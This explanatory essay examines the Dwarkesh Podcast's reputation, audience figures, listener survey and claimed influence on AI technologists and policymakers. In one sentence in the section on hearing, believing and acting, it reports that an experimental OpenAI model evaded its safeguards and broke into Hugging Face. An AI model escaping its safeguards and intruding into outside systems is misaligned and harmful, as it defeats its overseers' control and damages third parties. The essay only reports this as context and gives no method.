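# The Dwarkesh Podcast: its audience, its reputation and its influence on technologists and policymakers

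## The podcast and the claims made for its influence

The Dwarkesh Podcast is a long-form interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, started it in 2020 while he was studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He first called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century club of industrialists and natural philosophers in Birmingham. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich writes in *Between Hype and History*, a February 2026 review essay in American Affairs, that the first guests came from George Mason University's economics department and that Patel often recorded in his bedroom. He turned towards AI a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, with interviews of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Nat Friedman.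 He later renamed the show after himself and moved to San Francisco.

Guests now include the heads of the largest AI companies, among them Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Historians and economists still appear. In *Robert Caro*, Patel (2026) talked with the biographer, then 91, about material he had cut from his books. Interviews usually last hours, and a few have run past seven. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he picks a guest by asking whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparation, which helps explain why the conversations get so technical. He has never worked for an AI company. In 2025 he and Gavin Leech published *The Scaling Era*, a book made mostly of interview excerpts.

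### AGI, timelines and the race

When Patel talks to people in AI, they often discuss how soon machines will match human ability and what that will mean for relations between the United States and China.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI well beyond that level. Neither term has an agreed test, so a predicted date means little unless the speaker explains what they expect by then. Someone who has in mind a machine that can do any office job will name a later year than someone who has in mind a machine that programs superbly.

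A timeline belief is a person's estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The last chapter of *The Scaling Era* collects such estimates from Patel's guests. The estimates run from 2025 to 2040, and some guests declined to give one. Brown-Heidenreich reports the standard complaint that a number lends false precision to a guess, and the standard reply in San Francisco that the number is only the middle of a spread of possibilities. Asking people only for a year can therefore miss a change in their beliefs, because a person can keep 2032 as her middle estimate and still raise the chance of AGI within two years from 5 to 15 per cent.

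A race belief is the view that the United States and China are in a contest for advanced AI that one side must win. People can accept that there is a contest without accepting that it must have a single winner. Patel questioned the need for a single winner in his 2026 interview with Amodei, asking why China and America can't both have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's phrase for a great many copies of an AI that each match a top expert. An engineer who holds a timeline belief, such as that AGI will arrive in 2028, may still think the talk of a race foolish, and a defence official who is sure of the race may expect it to last thirty years. But people often hold both beliefs, since a contest looks more urgent when the finish seems close. Patel put both into the title of his June 2024 interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI: "China/US Super Intelligence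 Race, 2027 AGI, & The Return of History".

The guests disagree about AGI timelines, though. Patel's list of popular episodes on the show's home page includes one in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy puts AGI a decade away and another in which Amodei says the field is near the end of its exponential climb. A listener who believed every guest would have to keep revising her timeline.

### What the press and the show have claimed

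On 5 September 2024 TIME put Patel on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. In his entry, *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), Tharin Pillay described him as "vital listening for those working on the technology". Pillay interviewed Patel and quotes him at some length, but quotes no engineer or researcher. The only named support for the claim about people working on AI is praise from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and from Zuckerberg, who had been a guest that April. The entry also includes the criticism that podcasts like Patel's are too friendly to technology leaders and let them ramble, but the source linked for this is a Bloomberg newsletter about a different interviewer, Lex Fridman.

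The phrase "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster" comes from The Economist's *Dwarkesh Patel*. It appears in the short description of a 17 April 2025 episode of Money Talks, the newspaper's business podcast, on which Patel was a guest with a book to discuss. The episode's title goes further and calls him "the man who has the ear of Silicon Valley". As support, the description names two of his own guests, Zuckerberg and Nadella. The guest list is decent evidence that powerful people will talk to Patel, but it doesn't show whether they or their employees listen to his interviews with other people.

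TRIGGERnometry's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), a notice for another podcast on which Patel appeared, has since used the phrase as a credential, calling it "a hell of a title" that he holds and giving no source. It also cites the TIME list but dates it to the previous year, when the list was well over a year and a half old. A reader who saw all three pages might count three publications in agreement, but the third adds no new evidence.

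In an April 2026 New York Times profile, Benjamin Wallace reported on Patel's personal ties to people in the AI industry. These ties are relevant to his access to guests and his independence from them, but they are much weaker evidence about what his listeners think.

The boldest claim about the audience comes from an advertisement, *Sponsor the podcast*, in which Patel tells would-be advertisers that "top leaders and decision makers" in government, technology and AI trust the show. He supports the claim about technology with a survey of listeners, though he warns that they found it through his own Twitter account. He offers much less evidence about government, since the job shares he gives cover chief executives, other executives, engineers and researchers but not officials. Brown-Heidenreich, who admires the show, writes that the American political elite is "largely oblivious" to what is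 happening in AI. That remark is about understanding rather than listening habits, but it fits poorly with the idea that Washington's decision makers look to Patel's interviews for guidance.

Her essay also offers first-hand testimony from a listener, which the press verdicts lack. By Patel's mid-twenties, she writes, she was one of "many" people who relied on his interviews to help them make sense of AI. The "many" is only her impression, but she can speak directly about her own thinking, whereas the other verdicts concern popularity.

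Kyle Paoletta is much less friendly to the show in *Autonomous agents*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in December 2026. He groups it with *All-In*, *TBPN* and *The a16z Show* as podcasts "produced by and for the AI insiders", and he finds in Patel a "wide-eyed wonder" at the technology. Paoletta considers the insularity a fault, while Patel presents much the same quality as an asset on the show's sponsor page. Paoletta has no advertising to sell, so his similar description of the audience lends Patel's some support, but it does not show what share of lab staff listen.

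The favourable accounts also rely on the same few people, so they are less independent than they might seem from their number. The TIME entry presents Zuckerberg as an admirer, the Economist's blurb presents him as a prize guest, and the sponsor page presents him as both. Nadella appears as a guest in the blurb and as both guest and listener on the sponsor page.

### Hearing, valuing, believing and acting

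Calling a podcast influential among elites can mean that they hear it, value it, change their beliefs because of it, or act differently as a result. Writers easily move from one of these claims to another. "Vital listening" and "favourite" mean that people hear and value the show. "Has the ear of" suggests something stronger, and a place on a list of influential people implies effects on the world. Each claim needs its own evidence, as the example of an invented listener shows.

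Suppose an engineer works at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. She puts even odds on AGI by 2035. She then listens to an interview with a researcher who argues that AGI will come much sooner. A month later, she tells a friend that she now puts even odds on AGI by 2031.

That she heard the interview is the easiest part to establish, but the usual figures don't measure even that. A subscriber count measures how many people an episode reaches, and an audience survey measures the shares of listeners who hold various jobs. A claim about lab engineers depends on the share of lab engineers who listen. If a show has 100,000 listeners and 1 per cent of them work at frontier labs, that makes 1,000 people, which is a tenth of the workforce if the labs employ 10,000 and half of it if they employ 2,000. The direct way to find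 out would be to ask a random sample of lab staff which episodes they had heard, and how much of each. A self-selected sample, in which people choose whether to answer, can prove that such listeners exist but gives no reliable estimate of how common they are.

She may have heard the interview without thinking much of it, since people play podcasts while they cook. Better signs that she values the show would be that she finishes the long episodes, sends them to colleagues, or ranks Patel above her other sources when someone with no connection to him asks. Public praise from executives is a weaker sign, because guests have reason to be gracious and Patel chooses which compliments go on the sponsor page. Advertisers are mostly buying attention and trust. A company that sells software to engineers has no stake in when they expect AGI, so even excellent evidence that the show has their attention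 and trust might not show whether it changes their beliefs.

Her new date is harder to credit to the show. Suppose that in the same month her employer finished training a new model, and it began to complete jobs that used to take her a day. The model could have moved her from 2035 to 2031 even if she had never heard the episode, and it could also be why Patel invited that particular guest. It would then be a common cause, a third factor that affects both the show's content and its listeners' beliefs, and it would make a merely timely podcast look persuasive. Something like this happened on a national scale in the summer of 2026. Paoletta describes how arguments that had long circulated on insider podcasts reached the wider public after an experimental OpenAI model evaded its safeguards and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Patel devoted a monologue to the episode.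 The break-in alone explains why his output and public concern both turned to the same subject that summer.

The labs may also influence the show. Brown-Heidenreich describes a small world in which researchers know each other from university, former jobs and house parties, and exchange ideas through Signal chats, shared documents, informal blogs and Patel's interviews. Patel has also had countless unrecorded conversations with these people. If he picks up an argument from a lab researcher over dinner and puts it to a guest the next week, our engineer may be hearing her own colleagues' opinion repeated. Brown-Heidenreich calls the circle in *The Scaling Era* "a community talking to itself". In such a community, one would expect a show and its listeners to agree closely whether or not the show had persuaded anybody.

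A trial could separate these possibilities. A researcher would recruit several hundred lab engineers, record their timelines, and randomly assign half to hear the AI interview and half to hear Patel's conversation with Robert Caro. Over the following month, both groups would be exposed to the same events and new models. If the first group's median estimate moved from 2035 to 2031 and the Caro group's moved from 2035 to 2033, the interview would account for two of the four years. The researcher would need to question both groups again some months later to see whether the effect lasted. The trial would still miss any influence the first group had on the second, and it could not measure the effect of years of regular listening. It should record individual answers as well as averages, because an interview could push some engineers towards earlier dates and others towards later ones without changing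 the average.

Without a trial, the most useful evidence would be dated records of what she believed before and after the interview, along with a specific argument from it that she credits and had not met elsewhere. Her word alone, given a year later, would be weaker evidence, because people often misremember what changed their minds, and a memorable interview is easier to recall than a gradual change in opinion around the office.

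Suppose finally that the engineer leaves product work for a team that studies AI safety. To trace the move to the interview, one would need to know what reasons she gave when she asked for the transfer, and what colleagues did who had reached the same timeline by another route. Many people shorten their timelines and stay in the same job, and others move for the pay or because a manager asked them to. It is just as hard to trace government policy to beliefs about an AI race. An official who hears an interview about China and then backs limits on chip exports may have favoured those limits for years, for reasons of trade or defence. Another official may never have heard of Patel and still act on an argument from his show, because an aide who listens put it in a memo. A survey of officials' listening habits would miss that influence.

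## How many people listen, and how the audience grew

Patel's sponsor page tells advertisers that engagement is "high, and growing fast", but he gives no total for views, downloads or subscribers. Estimates come from his passing remarks, the counts that platforms display, and tracking companies, some of which copy those counts while others guess.

### From a few hundred listeners to 1.4 million subscribers

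Patel had a "few hundred listeners" when he left college, according to a progress update he posted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site around August 2024. One of them liked the show enough to pay him to make it full time. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from 2025, he recalled "a couple hundred people" and spoke of three years with about 1,000 followers. These figures are from memory, and a tiny beginning makes a good story, but he also describes being close to quitting for two years, which is more consistent with a small audience.

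Shortly before 9 June 2024, Patel wrote in an advertisement for an editor that his YouTube channel had "almost 4x-ed in the last 2 months". He didn't say whether he meant subscribers or views. The growth overlapped with his first interview of Zuckerberg that April, but Patel gives more of the credit to clips. Around the end of 2023 he had offered $2,000 for the best clips from old episodes, and he found some of his editors that way. In *AMA* he estimated that at least half of the podcast's growth had come from YouTube Shorts, the site's brief vertical videos. In the August 2024 update he wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of people got some value from the show, but again didn't say what he had counted.

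The numbers for 2026 are firmer. LunarCrush's *@dwarkeshpatel Dwarkesh Patel*, a tracking page for the YouTube channel, showed 1.2 million followers in mid-February, up 95 per cent in a year. The channel must have had a little over 600,000 in February 2025 and gained nearly 50,000 a month over the next year. CreatorDB's *Dwarkeshpatel* (2026), a similar page, showed 1.4 million on 4 September, including 74,000 gained in the previous 90 days. That is about 25,000 a month, roughly half the earlier pace. In December, Columbia Journalism Review put the count at more than 1.4 million.

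Patel's other audiences are smaller or harder to measure. He had about 235,600 followers on X by June 2026. Only paying customers can see his newsletter's subscriber count on Reletter, a newsletter database, or the estimate of his podcast's listeners on Rephonic, a podcast database. Castbox, a podcast app, displayed 3,596 subscribers and 83,942 plays in March 2026, an average of about 700 plays for each of the show's 120 episodes. These are actual counts, but they cover only one app.

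| Date | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| On leaving college | Listeners, from memory | "few hundred" | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| About August 2024 | People who value the show, unit unstated | "hundreds of thousands" | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| February 2025 | YouTube subscribers | about 615,000, by calculation | LunarCrush |
| February 2026 | YouTube subscribers | 1.2 million | LunarCrush |
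| February 2026 | "Engagements" per full interview, probably close to views | about 240,000 to 4.9 million | LunarCrush |
| March 2026 | Subscribers on one podcast app | 3,596 | Castbox |
| June 2026 | X followers | about 235,600 | X profile |
| September 2026 | YouTube subscribers | 1.4 million | CreatorDB |
| December 2026 | YouTube subscribers | more than 1.4 million | Columbia Journalism Review |
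| Undated | Newsletter subscribers | behind a paywall | Reletter |

### What each number counts

A YouTube channel's subscriber count includes people who stopped watching years ago and leaves out everyone who watches without subscribing. It also depends on how well the channel asks viewers to subscribe. *He started a podcast to meet billionaires* (Sataua, 2026) describes a test by the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani's team. The team gained one subscriber for every 232 views when it asked viewers to subscribe straight after the trailer, and one for every 537 views when it didn't. Two shows with equally keen viewers could therefore gain subscribers at very different rates.

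A view is one play of one video, so watching forty seconds of a clip can add as much to a channel's total as watching a two-hour interview. Someone who watches the interview over two days may add two views. A download means only that an app requested an audio file, and some files are never played because many apps fetch new episodes automatically.

On 4 June 2026, MyPodcastData listed the show tenth in Spotify's technology charts for both the United States and Britain. These ranks compare the show with its competitors in each country on that day, but do not measure how many people listen. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so the same rank probably represents audiences of very different sizes.

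Adding these figures together would count the keenest listeners several times, because one fan may subscribe on YouTube, follow the audio feed on Spotify, read the newsletter and follow Patel on X. Shows also count their audiences in different ways and over different periods. *The Knowledge Project*, another long interview show, reports on fs.blog an average of over 150,000 audio downloads per episode in the first 180 days. It separately lists 50,000 to 2 million YouTube views, and claims 500,000 to 1 million impressions on X, where an impression is a post appearing on somebody's screen. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software publication with its own podcast, adds video and audio together and reports 500,000 to 650,000 views per episode in the first 30 days. These figures don't show which of the two shows has more listeners.

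### Estimates made from chart positions

In June 2026 the podcast-data site CastFox estimated that each new episode of Patel's show drew between 682,000 and 2.2 million listeners within about a month. CastFox based this range on the show's chart positions in 49 countries rather than on a measurement of its audience. It assigned each position a band of monthly listeners and apparently added up the bands. It gave the same band, 300,000 to 1 million listeners, to thirteenth place in Australia's technology chart and eighteenth place in the United States, which has more than ten times Australia's population.

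CastFox also estimated that the podcast reached 2.3 million to 7.4 million people a month and had 909,000 to 3 million "active followers". The per-episode estimate is almost exactly 30 per cent of the monthly one at both ends of the range, and the follower estimate is almost exactly 40 per cent. CastFox seems to have made one guess and multiplied it by two fixed fractions, so the three estimates probably don't provide independent support for one another. It had tracked only 5,700 followers, so even its lowest estimate of active followers is about 160 times what it had observed.

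CastFox also labelled the show as daily, although it listed only five episodes between 29 April and 4 June. MyPodcastData gives an average of one episode every 17 days, and Rephonic lists the show as twice monthly. Moon FM's feed has four episodes in October 2026 and four in November. If CastFox's formula uses the release schedule, the wrong label matters a great deal, because dividing a month's listening among thirty episodes gives a much smaller audience per episode than dividing it among four.

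CastFox doesn't publish the model behind its range, so outsiders can't check it, though the range is wide enough that it may still include the true audience. A journalist who wrote that the show has "up to 2.2 million listeners" would be repeating an assumption about how many listeners thirteenth place in Australia represents.

Sites that copy real counts make mistakes as well. Choppity, a video-clipping service that ranks AI podcasts, still listed the channel at 450,000 YouTube subscribers in July 2026, although it had about 600,000 in February 2025. CreatorDB listed a gain of 74,000 subscribers for both the past 90 days and the past 365. The yearly figure can't be right, because the channel grew from about 1.2 million to about 1.4 million subscribers between February and September alone.

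### Which episodes drew most

In the 2024 update, Patel said his most popular guest was Sarah Paine, a historian of strategy at the Naval War College. He also said his episodes with Aschenbrenner and with the AI researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas were more popular than those with some famous chief executives. After recording with Bricken and Douglas, he had warned them that the conversation might be too technical for most people, but it went viral.

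Patel gave a slightly different order in 2025. In *AMA* he put Paine's several appearances first, then the geneticist David Reich, then Nadella and Zuckerberg, then the researchers and Aschenbrenner, and then the heads of the AI labs. That June, he advertised a new set of lectures by Paine as coming from "my most popular guest, 4 times over".

LunarCrush's February 2026 figures allow a partial check. LunarCrush doesn't define the "engagements" it counts, but the numbers are far too large to be likes or comments and are probably close to views.

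| Full episode | Posted | "Engagements" by mid-February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Paine, on the war for India | January 2025 | 4.9 million |
| Sarah Paine, first interview | October 2023 | 4.6 million |
| David Reich | August 2024 | 1.9 million |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Sarah Paine, on the end of the Cold War | December 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Elon Musk | February 2026 | 823,000 |
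| Mark Zuckerberg, second interview | April 2025 | 359,000 |
| Satya Nadella | November 2025 | 312,000 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | 240,000 |

Paine was still well ahead, but the Musk and Amodei interviews were only days old, so their totals had further to rise. The claim about technical conversations is harder to test, because LunarCrush selects posts by recent activity and its list leaves out the episodes with Bricken and Douglas. Sutskever drew more than three times as many engagements as Zuckerberg or Nadella, which fits Patel's view that an interesting researcher can outdraw a more famous executive. But Sutskever is also famous and now runs his own lab, so his numbers are weak evidence for that view.

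The clips lean even further from AI. The biggest on LunarCrush's list, with 18 million engagements, is about money laundering, and well over half of the entries feature Paine, usually on the Soviet Union or the Second World War. A clip of Hassabis on the fastest way to AGI got 34,000. If Shorts brought in half of the show's growth, many of the 1.4 million subscribers probably came for Cold War history. Patel has joked that, judged by viewing time, "I host the Sarah Paine Podcast where I occasionally talk about AI". For the question of what listeners believe about AGI, view counts for the AI interviews measure reach better than the subscriber count does. Those interviews get from a few hundred thousand to a little over a million views each.

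Newsletter readers seem to prefer Patel's essays to his interviews. From late April to the end of June 2025, his essay on why he didn't think AGI was right around the corner received 1,189 likes, while the interviews, including one with Zuckerberg, received between 37 and 103 each.

### Small groups in large audiences

Patel has a modest following by the standards of mass-audience interview shows. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Idiot* (2025) reported that Lex Fridman had close to five million YouTube subscribers, about three and a half times Patel's latest count, and some 4.4 million followers on X, about nineteen times Patel's. Shamani overtook Joe Rogan on YouTube when he passed 22 million subscribers in November 2026, nearly sixteen times as many as Patel, though Sataua notes that Edison Research still ranks Rogan as the most listened-to podcaster in the United States.

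A show far smaller than Patel's can also have powerful listeners. The Australian Joe Walker Podcast averages 35,000 views or listens per episode, and its sponsor kit quotes Andrew Charlton, a long-time fan and the cabinet secretary who leads the Australian government's AI strategy.

Audience totals can't show whether the people building AI listen to Patel, because there are too few of them to change the totals noticeably. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier labs employ 6,000 technical staff in total and that one of his AI interviews reaches 500,000 people. If all 6,000 listened, they would make up 1.2 per cent of the audience, and if they all stopped listening, the next interview would still reach 494,000 people. LunarCrush's figures for the Nadella and Zuckerberg interviews differ by 47,000, nearly eight times the assumed workforce. If all 6,000 subscribed on YouTube, they would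 add about as many subscribers as the channel was gaining every week in the summer of 2026.

Smaller groups would be even harder to see. If all 535 voting members of the United States Congress listened, they would make up about 0.1 per cent of the same audience.

Growth can mislead in the same way. Suppose a series of clips about Stalin doubles the audience to a million, but none of the new listeners work at a lab. Lab employees' share of the audience falls from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, although the same number of them are still listening.

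## What surveys say about who listens

In June 2024, Patel surveyed his audience about what they did for a living, and about 660 listeners and viewers answered. Roughly 41 per cent said they were engineers, 25 per cent researchers and 15 per cent chief executives, and 45.1 per cent said they worked in AI. Patel reports these figures on the Dwarkesh Podcast's sponsor page, where they still appeared in August 2026.

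### The questions behind the percentages

At the top of the form, the Dwarkesh Podcast (2024) told listeners that Patel wanted to learn more about them and needed the answers "to show potential sponsors". That is an ordinary reason to survey an audience, but stating it let fans know which answers would help him. An executive who liked the show had a little more reason to take part than a student, and anyone guessing at a budget had a little reason to guess high. The form didn't ask for a name or employer, so Patel had no easy way to check the answers.

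Patel's wording for advertisers is sometimes stronger than the wording on the survey form. The head counts below are calculated on the assumption that all 660 people answered every question.

| Group on the sponsor page | Share | People, roughly | What respondents had told Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs | 14.5% | 96 | They ticked "CEO" as an occupation |
| Other senior executives | 7.8% or 9% | 51 or 59 | They ticked "C level or VP level executive" |
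| Engineers | 40.8% | 269 | They ticked "Engineering" |
| Researchers | 24.3% or 25% | 160 or 165 | They ticked "Research" |
| Currently working in AI | 45.1% | 298 | They worked in AI, including products, startups and academia |
| Control a yearly budget above $1 million | 18.2% | 120 | The budget they controlled, or, for founders, total cash on hand |
| Have acquired something worth over $100,000 for their company | 23.7% | 156 | The cost of the dearest item they had "helped" to acquire |
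| Founders of their own company | 18.9% | 125 | They were working on a startup they had founded |
| Currently working at a startup | 23.6% | 156 | They worked, or had once worked, at a startup they hadn't founded |

The difference is clearest in the startup figure. The form had no separate option for people who currently worked at someone else's startup, so the 23.6 per cent probably include some who had left one years before.

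Two of the shares differ between the summary at the top of the sponsor page and the fuller account below it. The share of other senior executives is 7.8 per cent in the summary and 9 per cent below, and the share of researchers is 24.3 per cent in the summary and 25 per cent below. Rounding can't explain either difference, since 7.8 rounds to 8 and 24.3 to 24. Leaving out people who skipped the question can't explain the executives' figure either, because that would have raised the share of CEOs by the same proportion, to about 16 per cent or more. Perhaps Patel took the two sets of figures at different times, or sorted the write-in answers differently. The difference for executives amounts to about eight people, so it hardly affects the overall results, but nobody seems to have corrected it in two years.

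Respondents could tick several occupations, so the four shares in the summary may count some people more than once. Executives, engineers and researchers together make up 87.4 per cent of respondents if nobody ticked two of those boxes, but 40.8 per cent if every executive and researcher also ticked "Engineering". The true figure lies somewhere between, and Patel hasn't published the overlap.

### Chief executives of what?

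Suppose two friends founded a company in the spring of 2024 to build a coding tool, one as chief executive and the other as chief technology officer, and both wrote code all day. Patel's form would count them as one CEO, one other senior executive and two engineers. If they had raised $1.5 million and spent $500,000 a year, each could truthfully have reported a yearly budget of $1.5 million, because the form invited founders to give their total cash on hand.

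The form had no question about company size, so the responses don't distinguish this pair from the head of a large firm. But the 125 or so founders outnumber the 96 or so CEOs, and many of the CEOs are probably founders. Founders also answer other online surveys of AI builders in large numbers. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* reports that "Founder / CTO" was the most common role in its May and June 2026 survey, at 23 per cent.

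Patel also tells advertisers that the audience "influences billions of dollars in annual tech spend". The 120 or so respondents with budgets above $1 million must together control at least $120 million. They would need to average nearly $17 million each to reach $2 billion, which could happen if a few were executives at very large companies. Patel may instead have extrapolated from the survey to his whole audience. The survey asked about budgets of every kind, so either total would include wages and rent as well as technology.

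"Working in AI" is just as broad. The Dwarkesh Podcast form gave "product/startups/research/ or academia, etc" as examples, which covers both a scientist training a new model at OpenAI and a salesman at a chatbot company. Respondents named their industry but not their employer, so the survey can't show how many of them worked at frontier labs. It also had no questions about their views on AGI or China.

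### The missing figure for government

Patel's sponsor page for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives no figure for the "top leaders" in government, but he must have had a count because the form listed "Policy & Government" among the occupations.

He may have left out the government figure because it was small. The omission alone doesn't prove this, since he also gives no figures for students, investors or product managers, who had boxes of their own. But he does make a claim about "top" people in government, which he had data to support, and he makes no such claim about students or product managers. In a sample of 660, 1 per cent is about seven people. Even a much larger share wouldn't have shown how senior these listeners were, since a town planner, a think-tank intern and a cabinet secretary could all have ticked the same box.

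### Sampling error and self-selection

If Patel had drawn his 660 respondents at random from all his listeners, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on the share working in AI would be

1.96 × √(0.451 × 0.549 ÷ 660) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The true share would then probably lie between about 41 and 49 per cent.

But he recruited them through X, so someone who watched Sarah Paine's lectures on YouTube and never used X was unlikely to see the form. Those who did see it chose whether to fill it in. The margin of error accounts for neither problem, because it measures only chance variation from random sampling.

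About 298 respondents worked in AI and 362 didn't, so about 45 per cent of the sample worked in AI. If listeners who worked in AI were twice as likely as the others to see the form and answer it, the 298 should be halved to 149 to correct for this. The share working in AI would then be 149 out of 511, or about 29 per cent. For any group, if *s* is its share in the survey and *r* is how many times likelier its members were than other listeners to see the form and answer it, its true share is *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

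| How likely the group was to answer, compared with other listeners | Working in AI | Budget above $1 million | CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 62% | 31% | 25% |
| Equally likely | 45% | 18% | 14.5% |
| Twice as likely | 29% | 10% | 8% |
| Five times as likely | 14% | 4% | 3% |
| Ten times as likely | 8% | 2% | 2% |

Nobody knows which row is right. For people in AI, twice as likely seems a low estimate, because so much discussion of AI happens on X and Patel's posts there attract people interested in it. The heads of big companies may well belong in the top row, because busy people have little reason to complete a form that starts by asking for their income.

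A bigger survey of the same kind wouldn't help much. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) warns, about a poll of 7,258 web developers, that those who already use AI and care about it are probably more likely to fill in a survey about AI. With that many respondents, Patel's margin of error would shrink from 3.8 points to about 1.1, but if AI workers were still twice as likely to answer, his estimate would remain 16 points too high.

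Patel could have reduced the bias with answers he already had. The form asked whether people used YouTube, Spotify, Apple Podcasts or the transcript, and he can get each platform's share of his audience from its own figures. If 30 per cent of respondents watched on YouTube but 70 per cent of the real audience did, he could count each YouTube respondent a little over twice and each of the others a little under half. This wouldn't correct for differences between YouTube viewers who follow him on X and YouTube viewers in general. The sponsor page shows no sign of this adjustment, and he hasn't published the answers about platforms or about how people discovered the show.

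The survey's age is another reason for doubt. More than half of the channel's 1.4 million YouTube subscribers in September 2026 had joined since the survey, many of them probably through clips about the Cold War. That growth should have lowered the share who work in AI, although many more people now work in AI, which would raise it. Applying the survey's shares to today's subscribers is crude, and would give about 203,000 chief executives (14.5 per cent) and some 630,000 people working in AI, which shows the danger of relying on the old figures.

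Still, unless many respondents lied, a few hundred people who worked in AI in some capacity were listening to the podcast in June 2024, and several dozen ran companies of some size.

### Scoring an audience by its importance

Two outsiders have tried to put a number on the value of an audience. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to spend money where it does the most good. They wanted to know which makers of videos about AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from advanced AI, give donors the most for each dollar. Their model was GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities in this way. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), they proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

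quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms estimate how many minutes people spent watching. Where a channel didn't supply its own data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video. *Qa*, the quality of the audience, equals 1 for a random sample of humanity, usually falls between 0.1 and 100, and could reach a billion if the American president were the only viewer. *Qf* measures how well a video conveys its message and how much that message matters. The average video by Robert Miles, a British explainer of AI safety, is set at 1. *Qm* runs from 1, for the message the evaluator most wants people to hear, to −1, for its opposite. Abramovitch and Chen then divided the total by the videos' production costs, net of advertising income.

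If viewers watch a third of a hypothetical two-hour interview on average, 500,000 views yield about 20 million viewer minutes. Abramovitch gave technical podcasts such as *The Cognitive Revolution*, another interview show about AI, an audience weight (*Qa*) of 6 and a *Qf* of about 0.5. With those values, an evaluator who half agrees with the message sets *Qm* at 0.5 and gives the interview a score of 30 million. An evaluator who thinks the audience includes the heads of the AI labs might raise *Qa* to 60, which makes the score 300 million. One who considers the message harmful could give the same interview a score of minus 30 million.

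Abramovitch and Chen argued "for a while" about whether to include Patel's show, then left it out, so it has no score. Chen wanted to include it because it reaches important people, but Abramovitch thought very few of its episodes counted as AI safety. In the comments below the article, Chen gave Patel the "strongest audience quality" of anyone and said heads of state and giant companies were "on the record as fans", though he named none. Abramovitch also rated the audience very highly, and pointed to what trading firms pay to advertise on the show.

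One commenter couldn't see why Abramovitch and Chen had excluded a show when they had multipliers for this purpose. They could have entered a high *Qa* and a low *Qm* and let readers change both. The commenter expected Patel to do well, since he has an influential audience and solid revenue. But the formula divides by cost minus income, so a podcast whose sponsors cover nearly all its costs gets an enormous score, and one that makes a profit gets a meaningless score. Abramovitch admitted that *The Cognitive Revolution*'s revenues "somewhat" broke his formulas.

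Readers could in any case have learned little about who listens from a Patel score, because *Qa* is an assumed input to the formula. Abramovitch and Chen considered setting it by income. World income averages about $12,000 a head, so an average American would have counted as seven people. They decided against this because it would be too controversial and because they cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. The weights they chose reflect whom they wanted to reach and their own impressions of who was watching.

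### Disputes over the model

The creators Abramovitch had ranked quickly challenged his data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short clips and the podcast *The Inside View*, wrote that the viewing figure for his TikToks was about ten times too low. He also said that viewers watched on average 12 per cent of his most popular podcast episodes, far less than a third. If Patel's interviews were similar, the hypothetical interview above would lose nearly two-thirds of its score. Miles calculated that mistakes about his funding and viewing figures had made his cost-effectiveness look at least twelve times too low, although part of that gap came from Abramovitch counting unpaid time as a cost.

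The quality weights also depended heavily on who chose them. Abramovitch's three factors for *The Inside View* multiplied to 0.2, while Trazzi's own estimates multiplied to 2.7, more than thirteen times as much. Trazzi supported his audience weight partly with the price advertisers paid to reach his viewers, a figure that at least came from outside the argument.

Several commenters doubted that minutes watched were worth counting. One suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that the drop was slight, and asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video under a minute long. If the value of each additional minute falls steeply, Patel's multi-hour interviews are worth much less than their length suggests, but if people need many hours of argument before they change course, long interviews may be the best format. View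 counts can't show which is true, because they don't distinguish one person who watches a lot from many who watch a little.

A more basic complaint was that viewer minutes measure watching rather than its effects. One commenter compared them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out when the aim is to prevent malaria. Trazzi gave the example of a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to write to their elected representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, more than came from a video made with the same campaign group on a much bigger channel. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to alert the public to dangers from AI, described surveys that measured opinion directly. By the group's count, 22 per cent of people on average made a lasting change in their view of whether AI threatened human existence after seeing a piece of its media work.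 That result isn't about Patel's listeners, but someone could run a similar test on them.

### Fifty people in San Francisco

The argument over Patel led Abramovitch to poll people informally. Over three days he asked about 50 people variants of "who is your favourite AI safety creator" and "which AI safety YouTubers do you watch". He messaged four people who worked in AI safety and met the other 46 or so at Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, and at a social evening called Taco Tuesday. Abramovitch and Chen report that everyone named Robert Miles first. *The Cognitive Revolution* and AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, were the next most popular. Nobody named Patel, and people didn't describe him as an AI safety YouTuber when his name came up.

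This result doesn't necessarily contradict the show's reputation as essential listening in that city. Abramovitch had asked about a category, and a person who never misses one of Patel's interviews could still leave him out. Many of his episodes aren't about AI, and much of what his AI guests discuss is business or engineering. Trazzi made a related objection about the winner, arguing that Miles had been almost the only person to fit the label for eight years. He also said that Patel was "quite popular with that crowd", which is only his impression, though he knows the crowd.

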